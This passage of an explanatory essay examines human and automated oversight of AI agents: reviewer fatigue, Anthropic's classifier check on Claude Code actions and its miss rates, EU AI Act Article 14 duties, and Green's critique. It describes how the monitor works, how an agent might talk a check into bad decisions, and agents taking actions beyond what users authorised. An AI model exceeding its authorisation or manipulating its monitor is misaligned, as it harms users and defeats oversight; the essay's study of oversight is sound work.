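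Mitchell and colleagues advise against using a reviewer who benefits from approval, and against productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A programmer who supervises their own coding agent benefits from approval because they want the task finished. One told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, they weren't going to read anything. For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against tools that treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since these could make a permanent rule out of approvals a user gave when tired.

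### Automated checks and their errors

An automated check doesn't get tired, and it costs far less than a person. Anthropic's check for Claude Code is a second model that decides whether each potentially harmful action may go ahead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the check into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and tool results made the check worse at spotting actions that went too far.

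In tests on 10,000 real actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so these figures describe an early version.

The 17% is uncertain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic tuned part of the check on the same cases, so the check may do worse on new ones. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic writes that the check would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

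A company could use such a check to decide which actions a person reviews. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates above, the check flags 83 of them along with about 400 harmless ones. The reviewer then has about 483 cases instead of 100,000, and about one in six is dangerous. The other 17 dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them, and the company can estimate their number only if it also samples the actions the check didn't flag.

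The reviewer can also release dangerous actions that the check flagged. A reviewer who recognised only 30% of the 83 flagged dangerous actions would release the other 58. Reviewers would probably recognise more in a queue with so many real dangers, but the example is a reason to keep a flagged action blocked until the reviewer finds positive evidence that it is safe.

### What the EU AI Act requires

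Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. The Act also names automation bias and, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to enable awareness of it.

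Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest requirement. In Skitka's simulated flights, people who had learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong directives but missed just as many events the automation failed to announce. A provider could meet the requirement fully without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. This resembles a blind second review only if the second person judges the match independently rather than simply countersigning the first person's decision.

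Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm CMS (2026) says this law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the new deadlines for high-risk systems. The date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight under Article 14 among the duties that the original proposal would postpone.

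Annex III includes recruitment but not the routine payment of invoices, so the assistant in the running example would probably fall outside these duties. But CMS warns that a company that built its own agent to score and shortlist job applicants might count as the provider of a high-risk system, and it would then have to meet the provider's duties itself.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

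Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do what these policies ask of them. The policies then give a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed systems and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

The invoice example shows how a company that overestimates its reviewers could buy an assistant that loses it money. Suppose the assistant recommends 50 bad payments in 1,000, each costing the company $5,000, and saves $100,000 in staff time after the cost of review. If the company assumes its reviewers catch 90% of the errors, it expects to lose $25,000 to bad payments and come out $75,000 ahead. If they actually catch 30%, it loses $175,000 and ends up $75,000 worse off.

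Defenders of oversight can answer that a reviewer who catches 30% of errors still prevents $75,000 in losses. That is a good reason to keep the reviewer once the system is in use, but it doesn't justify the system itself. They can also point out that people the system has treated unfairly can appeal to a reviewer with the authority to overrule it. Green's concern about responsibility applies here too, because an agency can blame that reviewer for an error the reviewer had little chance of catching.

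Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and share much of his diagnosis, but they want to repair human oversight. They argue that nobody can test an AI agent in advance for everything it might do, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. They think reviewers fail largely because developers and employers give them poor tools, too much material and no time to recover. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits could help even when a reviewer's judgment is failing, because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing the failure. But much of the evidence for these measures comes from other kinds of work, and it is still unclear whether they are enough for AI agents.

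Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system. A private company has no equivalent of the second stage, but it can meet the first by testing its reviewers with planted errors before launch and using the measured detection rate when deciding whether to deploy the assistant.
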